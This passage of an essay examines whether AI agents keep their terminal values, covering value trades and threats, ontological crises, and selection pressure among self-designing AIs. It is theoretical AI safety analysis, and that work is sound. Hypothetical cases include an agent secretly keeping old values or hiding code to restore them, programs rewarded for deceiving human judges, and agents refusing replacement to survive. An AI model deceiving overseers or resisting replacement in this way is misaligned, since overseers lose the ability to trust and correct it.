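A more serious objection is that the paper describes goals without desire. If an employee tells her boss that she has the goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, she hardly has a goal at all. A desire here is whatever leads a system to choose acts it expects to bring about a certain result, whether or not any feeling is involved. Such a system would also choose to keep the goal, because it expects that dropping it would prevent the result.

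Southan defines a goal as an end an agent intends to bring about, and thinks an AI could have one without caring whether it keeps it. People often have other reasons to hold on to their goals. Gandhi may refuse the pill because he believes murder is wrong, and an egoist who stopped pursuing her own pleasure might have a worse life. But those reasons come from morality or well-being, and the argument for value preservation was supposed to work for an agent that has no moral beliefs and whose life can't go well or badly. Southan and colleagues assume a superintelligence of this kind. They allow that an AI might keep its goals for some other reason, for instance because its designers made them impossible to change.

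The dispute therefore depends on what having a goal means. Having the goal of making paperclips could mean ranking all possible futures by how many paperclips they contain, including futures where the agent wants something else. When such an agent chooses whether to keep its goal, it already ranks giving it up below keeping it, so the critics are right about this kind of agent. The realistic agents in the main preservation theorem are like this, since they score the whole future by their present values. Alternatively, a goal could be more like club membership, which obliges people to follow the rules only until they resign, and an agent could then give up its goal without breaking any rule.

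So the critics have the stronger argument about agents with a utility function over outcomes. It is less clear that every intelligent system must have such goals. If some systems care about their goals only while they have them, then because of the timing problem, means-rationality alone would not make them keep those goals.

If Southan and colleagues are right about all agents, means-rationality would permit an agent to keep its values or replace them with any others. Every value would be reflectively consistent, but none would be reflectively stable. This wouldn't favour survival or intelligence over paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips could rationally switch to pursuing intelligence, and the next day it could just as rationally switch to pursuing staples.

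### When giving up a value serves it

The critics' view of Marian also implies that if keeping a value is a means to achieving it, an agent should give the value up whenever doing so would achieve it better.

Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips has enough wire to make 1,000. A staple company offers to triple its wire if it starts to value staples as much as paperclips. Suppose also that, under the new values, each extra item of either kind counts for slightly less than the one before, so the agent would divide the wire evenly between the two.

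| What the agent does | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the offer | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accepts and changes its values | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Takes the wire but secretly keeps its old values | 3,000 | 0 |

The agent would most like to cheat, given its present values, but it can't if the company can check its program before handing over the wire. In that case it should accept, because 1,500 paperclips is more than 1,000, and it would be irrational to *keep* the old value. If the company only doubled the wire, the agent would make 1,000 paperclips either way and would have no reason to change. If the company offered less than double, the agent should refuse.

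Miller and colleagues expect three conditions to hold in most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would fail the second condition and would probably keep its values. The third could hold if an agent showed others its code, or if a group of agents agreed to let a trusted program read their code and report only what each one wants. An agent's behaviour might also reveal its values, whether or not it wished to.

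### Promises and bargains

An agent may gain from changing its values even if nobody asks it to. In one case from Miller and colleagues, Alice can be nice or mean to an agent, and the agent promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose her being nice is worth 100 paperclips to the agent and the reward would use up 40. Once Alice has been nice, the agent would only lose paperclips by rewarding her, so it wouldn't. Alice foresees this and is mean, and the agent gets nothing. If it had visibly changed its values so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would have trusted it, and it would have ended up with 60 paperclips. A threat to punish her for being mean has the same problem, and a similar change of values would fix it.

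People often solve this problem by building a reputation. But an agent that can rewrite itself needs a good reputation less, because if it broke a promise, it could change its values to restore trust. Others would therefore rely less on its concern for its reputation. Refusing to change could also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this with a world where anyone could cast a spell that forced themselves to tell the truth. A defendant who didn't cast it before trial would look guilty.

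An agent can also lose by being unable to lie, so this doesn't clearly favour honesty as a terminal value. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the surrounding fields.

An agent that everyone knows to be honest would announce that the castle was strong whenever it was. If the agent stayed silent, the attacker would infer that the castle was weak. So the honest agent loses the castle half the time, while an agent that everyone knows might lie always suffers the raid but never loses the castle. If the harm from losing the castle is 100 and the harm from a raid is 30, the honest agent suffers an average harm of 50 and the other agent suffers 30. If the harm from a raid is 60, honesty is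 better.

The best change can also depend on other agents' values, as in bargaining. In another example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one changes its values so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both make this change, they can't agree and neither gets anything.

Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally with each other, and a fraction *q* of the agents one might meet insist on $80. An agent that also insists gets $80 from each ordinary agent and nothing from the others that insist, for an average of 80(1 − *q*). An ordinary agent gets $50 from each ordinary agent and $20 from each one that insists, for an average of 50(1 − *q*) + 20*q*. Insisting is better only if *q* is below 0.6. An agent that cares about money only as a way to buy wire should therefore adopt the new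 value if half the others have it, but not if three quarters do.

### Payment and threats

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes cases in which an agent changes its values because its position is weak. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. A criminal system might agree to add respect for the law to its utility function to avoid imprisonment. Omohundro considers it rare and artificial for a system to want to change its utility function, but Miller and colleagues expect some changes whenever an agent has to worry about how a few other powerful agents will treat it. How common the changes would be therefore depends on how many agents have power over one another.

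A threat can make an agent give up more than an offer could. The staple company's offer had to leave the paperclip agent with more than the 1,000 paperclips it could have made alone. But if a victorious enemy would otherwise destroy the agent and all its wire, accepting terms that let it make only ten paperclips would be better than refusing.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes an agent that abandons its value altogether. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer works out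 that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal and no longer wants paperclips at all.

The result also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Häggström says the example works for agents that use causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not for agents that use functional decision theory, which would consider that a visible disposition to refuse could deter the kidnapper.

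Another defence is to adopt a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail and let everyone know. But Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something until she gets what she wants, so an agent with too broad an aversion would refuse ordinary trade.

### Where the changes lead

Once an agent has really changed its values, it has the usual reason to protect the new ones. But its earlier self would have preferred only to appear to change, or to hide a program that later restored the old values. The new agent might therefore spend resources searching its own code for such a program. Other agents would worry about the same thing, so they would offer less for the change.

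A series of such changes can even turn an agent against its original value. In a case from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Suppose they make 1,500 of each together, whereas each would have made 1,000 of the kind it wanted alone. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values.

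Suppose a war would leave them with 200 of each item, while giving in would lead to 5,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared utility function, war scores 200 and giving in scores 2,500, so they give in. The agent that began by wanting paperclips now wants to get rid of them, although both changes were right by the values it had at the time.

To prevent this, the paperclip maximizer could have made the first change on the condition that it would accept later changes only if they were also better by its original values. It would then have chosen war and the 200 paperclips. But other agents will want to know how such conditions affect the values they are bargaining for. A thumbtack maximizer has little reason to trust a partner that has only just come to value thumbtacks and could easily stop the next time it modifies itself.

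An agent that gives up its values doesn't have to adopt ones that anyone else shares. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It visibly changes its values so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make as many green paperclips as they can, which is what the original agent would have wanted.

Whether an agent keeps its values can therefore depend on its circumstances, even if it reasons perfectly. Its new values depend on who makes the offer and on what terms. The paperclip agent might come to want staples if it meets the staple company, or healthy ecosystems if it meets Häggström's kidnapper. If it first met an agent that wanted only to survive and offered wire in exchange for help, it might come to value that agent's survival, but it would have accepted the same amount of wire to value staples.

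## Can a value stay the same when the agent's picture of the world changes?

An agent that bargains away its value knows what it is giving up, but an agent can also lose the ability to apply its value just by learning. The derivation of value preservation assumes that the agent's present utility function can score whatever the agent predicts. But the function applies to states of the agent's model of the world, and a better model may describe the world in different terms.

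An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its utility function no longer clearly applies. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its old model, temperature depends on how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. The agent must then work out which quantum states it wants before it can plan anything.

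Stating the goal in terms of the agent's sense data avoids the problem, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The builders of the temperature agent want a warm room, and an agent that cared only about the thermometer reading might tamper with the thermometer.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function *U* and building a map, φ, from the new model to the old one. For each state of the new model, φ gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The new state's utility is the average of *U* over those old states, weighted by their probabilities. The new utility function is written *U* ∘ φ, meaning φ is applied first, then *U*.

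The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states, in which the agent's actions move the world between states and each state produces a sensory signal. He pairs φ with a second map, from the old model to the new one, and looks for maps that make the two models agree. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensory signals should match too. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

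He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third, and split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore walks to the new right end, as most people would expect.

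But the old goal also fits the description "stand three steps from the left end". The table shows the utility of each place, from left to right, under the two descriptions.

| Reading of the goal | Old corridor | New corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand three steps from the left end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The two readings agree about every place in the old corridor, so nothing the agent wanted there could show which one it meant. They differ only once there is a fifth place. De Blanc prefers the first reading but allows that the second is barely plausible. A guard ordered to stand three paces from the door on the left would prefer the second.

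The measure of mismatch, not the agent's utility function, determines which reading is used. It favours the first reading partly because the agent can sense the end of the corridor. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it works only for certain kinds of model and would take too much computation for large ones.

The translation also keeps different values different. Each of the four old places corresponds almost exactly to a place in the new corridor, so two agents that disagreed about how good an old place was will also disagree about a new one. An agent that wanted to stand at the left end will still want to, however much it learns about corridors.

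### When nothing in the new model fits

Sometimes the new model contains nothing that corresponds to what the agent wanted. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI that wants as many people as possible to have souls that go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same might happen to any goal stated in terms of our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

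This AI's next actions would depend on how its utility function scores worlds without souls. If all such worlds score zero, the AI is indifferent between them. But if it still gives souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it will act as if they exist, because its choices make no difference to its score otherwise, so it might go on filling churches.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent in a similar position. It wants diamonds, and its programmers knew about atoms but not about nuclei, so it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a giant computer, built from such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. It therefore tries to make more diamond in the world outside the simulation. This agent has kept its value, but only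 because it can't accept better physics.

Tegmark concludes that the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He lists several such goals, so this test does not single out one lasting value. An AI could maximize its ability to predict the future, the computing capacity of the universe, the amount of consciousness in it, or the share of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, which would be a different goal for humans than for *E. coli*. Tegmark finds it hard to see why any one interpretation of "utility" would be special. Even goals stated in physical quantities may not stay well defined. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and that something else may underlie them.

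He also suggests that an AI that understood itself might find its goal banal and subvert it, as people subvert their genes' "goal" of reproduction by using contraceptives. But by his own account, people are loyal only to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them, so someone who uses contraceptives isn't giving up a terminal value of their own. The comparison supports the worry that designers will fail to give an AI the goal they intended, but it gives little reason to expect an AI to abandon the goal it has.

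### Do values and beliefs come apart?

These examples treat an agent's utility function as separate from its model of the world. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that agents divide so neatly. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls diagonality, the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones.

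One of her arguments starts from ontological crises. People most naturally state a utility function in terms of some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, so values and intelligence are correlated. For example, a paperclip is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but it may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

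Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can often describe the same behaviour. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values every paperclip at 1. It can set up a machine that makes 10 paperclips if it rains or one that makes 12 if it stays dry. The expected scores are 5 and 6, so it chooses the second machine. Another agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but values a paperclip made in the rain at only ½. Its expected scores are ⅔ × ½ × 10 = 3⅓ and ⅓ × 12 = 4, so it makes the same choice. Its scores are always two thirds of the first agent's, so the two agree on every such choice. Nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they differ in both beliefs and values or in neither.

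Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, since some part of an agent might still be unaffected by reasoning. She models an agent without such a part using logical induction, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true through a kind of betting market. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can settle at almost any number. But the algorithm still revises its estimates as it reasons and makes them consistent with one another. If terminal values resemble these estimates, thinking will change them but won't lead every agent to the same values.

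Nobody knows how much the agent's values would change. Taylor estimated the angle between intelligence and values at about 3 degrees, which is almost diagonal, though she admitted it was unclear what question she was answering. A commenter suggested 60 degrees.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that translating a value isn't the same as changing it. A commenter on Taylor's post suggested that a general algorithm might translate values from any ontology to any other, and said that the failure to find one so far was very weak evidence against it. Taylor answered that new theories of physics don't map neatly onto old ones, so any translation has to distort something. One could choose a measure of the distortion and minimize it, as de Blanc does, but she thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

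### The claim that no fixed goal survives

The most sweeping conclusion from ontological change comes from McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, a self-published paper that credits ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. It belongs to a project called Axionic Agency. McFadzean distinguishes a goal expression, which is a finite string of symbols or piece of program, from a utility function. The expression has no value for any outcome until the agent interprets it using a model of the world and a model of itself. His argument has four steps:

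1. Two models can make equally good predictions but divide the world up differently, and the same goal expression can then receive different values.
2. An agent that reflects will keep improving its models.
3. Even if its predictions converge, its interpretation of the goal need not.
4. Therefore fixed terminal goals are not stable under reflection.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because an interpretation that need not settle may still do so. McFadzean's theorem is weaker than his conclusion, since it states only that no amount of intelligence, learning or reflection is enough to *guarantee* a fixed terminal goal. An agent with stable goals must have something more, such as a preferred ontology or a rule about what stays the same when its models change. But intelligence doesn't supply an agent's utility function either, and a designer who can give the agent that function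 can also give it a rule for translating the function into new models.

De Blanc suggests something like this. Before anyone turned the agent on, the programmer would specify utilities in one ontology, and the method would translate them into all the others the agent might adopt. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, so changing its model would no more change its values than switching from cups to paperclips did for the agent that had always planned to switch in 2025. McFadzean proposes constraining how an agent may reinterpret its goals. If the constraints allowed only one reinterpretation at each step, it would be hard to say how such an agent differed from one with a fixed goal.

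A companion post for general readers, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), goes further and says that goals "cannot be" stable, though it later returns to the claim that nothing guarantees their stability. Its example is the goal of curing cancer as held in 1950, when, according to the post, people thought of cancer as a single disease. Researchers have since found hundreds of distinct kinds. This leaves choices open, such as which kind to treat first, but someone who had the goal in 1950 would still count a recovered leukaemia patient as a success and a heap of paperclips as irrelevant.

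For some concepts, mathematics can guarantee that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, observed in two widely separated chunks. Temperature meets two conditions:

- Once one knows the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal nothing more about the other.
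- One can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

Any other model that explains the connection between the chunks must then contain enough information to determine the temperature, because the temperature is part of what connects them. The result also holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately. The two models may disagree about other observations, as a classical and a quantum model would. So the temperature agent in de Blanc's example may find what it wants in its new model after all.

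The guarantee fails if a concept can't be worked out from each part alone, because another model could use the detailed state of a single part as its hidden variable, and that might not be enough to recover the concept. Temperature meets the conditions much more clearly than "human flourishing" does. The agent also still has to find the translation and use it. Still, McFadzean's first step overstates the problem if it means that every goal worth having could change meaning in an equally good model.

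Two agents can also share a concept without sharing a value. Both could translate temperature perfectly into quantum physics while one wanted the room at 20 degrees and the other at 30. McFadzean concedes that a goal such as producing an exact pattern of bits would be stable, but calls such goals trivial. Each pattern would still make a different stable goal, though these goals may be of little use to a designer.

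### Where a diamond maximizer might end up

Translating even a goal as simple as making diamonds can require a choice. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. An agent that knew nothing about nuclei couldn't have included the part about neutrons. When it learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains are built like ours but have smaller frontal cortexes.

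If every diamond the agent has made so far was carbon-12, its past doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamonds count. Suppose it can now make either 1,000 diamonds from carbon-12 or 1,200 from carbon-14. If "carbon" means six protons, it should make the 1,200. If "carbon" means six protons and six neutrons, those 1,200 are worth nothing and it should make the 1,000. Whichever reading it adopts, it will then have the usual reason to protect it.

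The agent could ask its programmers, but Arbital notes that if its goals described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it might have lost track of them in the same way. A commenter on the entry objects that the whole problem comes from writing the definition of diamond into the agent by hand. An agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same process again after its model of physics changed. That might well prevent the worst failures, but whether carbon-14 counts as diamond would then depend on how the agent learned.

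The diamond example came up again in a 2026 LessWrong discussion of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that claims, among other things, that changing world-models push agents towards valuing intelligence as an end. A commenter asked its author to imagine trying in good faith to keep making diamonds while becoming ever smarter. The commenter agreed that there would be ontological crises along the way, but said that one could still do something like making diamonds, and that there are many very different things one could end up doing with the universe.

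This is the reverse of attraction, since two exact copies of one agent could end up with different values. If an agent goes through ten crises and each allows two readings, a single starting value could lead to as many as 1,024 final ones. An argument that ontological crises lead to a single final value would need a separate reason why the permitted readings all favour the same value. Even an agent that always chose the reading that favoured intelligence would have more choices to make, because, as the commenter pointed out, there are endlessly many ways to be more intelligent, just as there is always more mathematics to learn in many directions.

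## Would competition between agents favour one terminal value?

If agents with one terminal value outgrew all the others, that value could come to dominate even if no agent ever changed its own values.

Suppose 100 agents want paperclips and 100 want staples. Each paperclip agent leaves two copies of itself, and each staple agent leaves three. The paperclip agents are now 200 out of 500, so their share has fallen from 50% to 40%, although every copy wants what its parent wanted. Their share would also fall to 40% if all the agents left equally many successors but a fifth of the paperclip agents' successors switched to staples.

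Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates these causes with an equation George Price devised for biology, which splits the change in any trait's average into two terms. The selection term is positive when holders of the trait leave more offspring than average. The mutation term measures how much offspring differ from their parents. The proofs that agents keep their values imply that the mutation term is zero, but they don't limit the selection term.

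### Nick Land on means that become ends

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that the supposed means, such as survival, resources and intelligence, are the real ends. In "Against Orthogonality", quoted in the blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He rejects the thesis and points out that even its defenders accept that advanced intelligence brings some values with it, namely the drives that Omohundro described. Omohundro, however, treats these drives as means to whatever the agent wants.

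Land argues partly from evolution. He claims that selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and that in time creatures come to want these things for their own sake. Intelligence improves every other means, so he concludes that it should become the highest end.

Biology supports the first part of this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes an animal that spits out a bitter berry. The taste stands in for natural selection, because disliking bitterness stops the animal from eating something that might kill it, even if it knows nothing about poison.

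But this process gave animals many ends, such as sweetness, warmth and company, rather than one supreme end. It also worked through crude stand-ins for survival, because animals can't calculate what will help them survive. An agent that can calculate this needs stand-ins less, so greater intelligence weakens the reason for means to become ends.

Land also holds that no mind becomes intelligent without a will to think. That may be true, but a paperclip maximizer has such a will as long as it expects thinking to lead to more paperclips.

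### An argument from selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, turns Land's view into an argument about competition. Its author concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, that intelligence wouldn't make it kind, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. The author also concedes that a crude optimizer with money and access to laboratories could do great harm before it reflected on its goals.

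The author denies "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals would remain a likely result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. Goals that involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and understanding the world better would have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". The author thinks that if there is a final attractor, it is the pursuit of intelligence itself.

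Some critics answered that the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. That is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't settle whether competition would leave only one goal.

The author thinks so mainly because a narrow goal uses up computing power. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must go on treating paperclips as its final aim after it learns that this aim was an accident of training. It must also turn down rewrites that would make its motives more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursue power directly. The author accepts that it could do all this, but expects it to lose to agents without this burden.

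Some of these burdens have little to do with paperclips, since every agent must hold off its rivals. Keeping a goal that arose by accident takes no effort unless the agent already prefers goals with a better origin. For example, people who learn why evolution made them love their children go on loving them.

Having to translate its goal and turn down useful rewrites could put an agent at a real disadvantage, but this would also apply to an agent that values intelligence for its own sake, since its idea of intelligence will change as it learns more about minds. Such an agent may also have a disadvantage of its own. Suppose agents grow fastest when they use 30% of their resources to become more intelligent. An agent that wants only to grow will stop at 30%, while one that values intelligence for its own sake will be tempted to use 31% and grow a little more slowly. Competition therefore favours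 intelligence only to the extent that it helps agents grow.

The author lists five findings that would count against the essay. Two concern competition. Agents that pursue intelligence might routinely lose to agents with narrow targets in complex environments, or a single dominant agent might lock in a narrow goal before selection could act. The other three concern what happens inside an agent. AI models might keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes, self-modifying systems might protect whatever goals they inherited, and reflection might not unsettle parochial goals in people or machines.

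The author says more clearly than most writers on this subject which findings would refute his or her view. But the opposite findings wouldn't be enough to establish it, because agents might still drift towards many different goals even if every narrow goal turned out to be unstable.

### Is survival the only goal that lasts?

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Anthony Berglas argues that every agent has only one ultimate goal, to exist. An apple tree's genes persist because juicy apples lead people to look after the tree, but making apples is not the tree's goal. In the same way, he thinks an AI makes paperclips only because people would otherwise switch it off.

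He then imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers that people no longer control. Through a random error, one of them loses the goal of making paperclips and reverts to the goal of existing. Because it no longer spends resources on paperclips, it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but sooner or later a puff of wind will knock it over, and it won't right itself.

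The image of a falling pencil assumes that an agent would still want to exist if it lost its other goals. But an agent with a utility function wants to exist because that helps it achieve those goals. The paperclip agent protects itself because it expects to make paperclips, so if an error deleted paperclips from its utility function, it would have no reason to protect itself. It would be as indifferent as Omohundro's system whose stored function always returns zero. To produce the competitor that Berglas describes, the error would have to install survival as a new terminal value. That might happen with enough errors, but it is a much more specific accident than a pencil falling over.

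Jamie Freestone reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that a thing can perpetuate itself without doing anything else, but can't do anything else for long without perpetuating itself. He concludes that self-perpetuation is the "final" goal, or perhaps the only one. He admits that the claim is tautological, because it amounts to saying that things that are bad at lasting tend not to last.

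But a precondition for every goal needn't be a goal itself. People need oxygen to do anything, but few live in order to breathe. Freestone also gives examples of creatures that undermine their own survival: predators overhunt their prey, some parasites kill their hosts too quickly, and almost every species that ever lived has died out. He imagines an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of some pointless task and then stops because nobody is left to run the power stations. The tautology is compatible with all of these cases, so we can't use it to predict what an agent will want.

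"Survival" is also ambiguous. An agent might want its present program, its copies or its line of successors to continue. This affects which agents win, because an agent that wants its present program to continue will refuse to be replaced by a better program, and so may lose to an agent that accepts replacement. Berglas expects AIs to swap components so freely that counting AIs may become meaningless, and then it is unclear what would survive.

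### What a 1% handicap does

The arguments for intelligence and for survival both assume that a goal such as making paperclips slows its holder down. Even a small handicap can be decisive. Suppose two agents start with equal stock, and whatever they invest doubles each period. One invests everything. The other turns 1% of its stock into paperclips each period and invests the rest, so it grows by a factor of 1.98 instead of 2. After 500 periods, it has 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, as much stock as the first.

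Harris proves a general version of this. If one group's long-run growth factor is above *b* and the other's is below *a*, where *b* is greater than *a*, then for large enough *t* the slower group's share after *t* periods is at most 1/(1 + (*b*/*a*)ᵗ). This bound shrinks to zero as *t* grows, so any constant growth disadvantage eventually reduces a group's share to almost nothing.

But the paperclip agent can postpone making paperclips until the competition is over. Until then it invests everything, as its rival does, and the two stay equal. The outcome depends on what other demands the agent has on its resources, and on whether those demands shrink.

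| Paperclip agent's handicap in period *t* | Size relative to its rival after 500 periods | Eventual relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 61% | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 50% | 50% |
| 1%, halving each period | 98% | 98% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The third row comes from an example by Harris, in which a line of programs dies out even though its handicap shrinks towards zero. A line can survive only if its handicaps shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the same condition applies to the risk of losing a value at each rewrite.

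Storing a definition of "paperclip" easily meets this condition. If the definition takes up 1% of the agent's resources at first and those resources double each period, the definition's share soon falls to almost nothing. The agent could also postpone most of the translation emphasised in the April 2026 essay. It doesn't need to know exactly what counts as a paperclip in quantum terms until it starts making them, as long as it keeps enough records to work this out later.

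Checking that each successor will still want paperclips is harder to postpone. A rival that didn't care who inherited its resources could skip the check and try riskier designs. If the two agents started at the same size and checking made the paperclip agent fall 0.1% further behind each period, it would be 61% of its rival's size after 500 periods and less than 1% after 5,000.

This seems to be the best argument that competition works against stable values. But it doesn't show that competition favours survival or intelligence as a terminal value. An agent that valued either one for its own sake, and wanted its successors to value it too, would have to check them just as the paperclip agent does. Only an agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checking, and its successors might want anything, including paperclips.

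Harris reviews a model from biology in which tolerance of errors can beat higher fitness. The model treats fitness as the height of a landscape, with each creature's offspring landing at random near their parent. If the parent is on a narrow peak, most of its offspring land off the peak, while the offspring of a parent on a broad hill stay high up. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation yields long-run growth of 0.76 per generation. A hill half as high but ten times as wide yields 0.90, so the population on the hill wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Harris warns that the model assumes small, reversible mutations, whereas a self-designing AI may produce descendants that have little in common with it.

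Competition does eliminate some values. An agent that heavily discounts the future turns its resources into paperclips at once and stops growing. Values that require spending now are also at a disadvantage. If an agent wants people to have enough to eat this year, it can't put off feeding them until it has beaten its rivals. If feeding them takes 1% of its resources in every period, it will fall behind exactly as the agent in the first row does. Concern for human welfare may be more exposed to competition than a wish for paperclips, because paperclips can be made later.

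Waiting works only if the competition ends or eases. Otherwise, the paperclip agent may keep its value forever and never make a paperclip, like the agents with no last period that keep putting off converting their resources.

### What converges in Harris's model

In Harris's main model, AI programs design their own descendants. The possible lines of descent form an infinite branching tree, and a program never reappears among its own descendants. Humans can't control which descendants a program proposes, but they control its fitness, the amount of computing resources they allocate to those descendants.

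Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program has only one possible descendant, and each descendant is less fit than its parent, fitness can fall to zero. To exclude such cases, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

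With locking and a finite upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach, average fitness converges to that limit, and the share of programs with fitness close to it tends to 100%. No single program has to reach the limit. In one of his examples, successive programs along the main line have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the population's average still converges to 1.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking isn't enough. Harris describes a line of programs in which each is so much fitter than the last that its offspring far outnumber everything that came before. Suppose 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 10% are the next program in the line, and 80% have zero fitness. At any late time, almost 80% of the population has zero fitness, even though average fitness becomes enormous. Harris doesn't know whether the average can keep returning to low levels.

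None of these theorems is about the programs' terminal values. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of four locked designs. Two have paperclips as their terminal value, with fitness 1 and fitness 2, and two have staples, also with fitness 1 and fitness 2. After ten generations, the fitter designs outnumber the others by 1,024 to 1, but they are still split evenly between paperclips and staples. Locking helps preserve this difference in values, because every locked copy of a paperclip program keeps paperclips as its terminal value.

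A terminal value would spread if holding it brought in more resources. Harris considers a case in which human judges decide which programs reproduce, and a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the judges. Under locking and bounded fitness, evolution maximizes both if they evolve independently. Similarly, if people gave computing power only to programs with staples as their terminal value, that value would spread. But then the people allocating the computing power would have selected the value, and another group could have selected paperclips.

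Harris leaves out strategic interaction between programs. With such interaction, the winner can depend on the population's starting mix. Suppose agents trade only with those who share their values, and each group's growth factor is 1 plus its share of the population. If 60% want paperclips and 40% want staples, the paperclip agents grow by a factor of 1.6 and the staple agents by 1.4. The paperclip share rises to 63% in the next period and approaches 100% over time. If 60% had wanted staples, the staple agents would have taken over instead. Competition can therefore eliminate all but one value even if nothing about that value explains why it won.

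### Could simple agents win?

Competition may not favour intelligence even as a means. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. Ants evolve slowly, but small programs could replicate using almost no resources, mutate quickly and copy useful mechanisms from their competitors. Huge numbers of them might beat a few very intelligent agents by being fast and varied.

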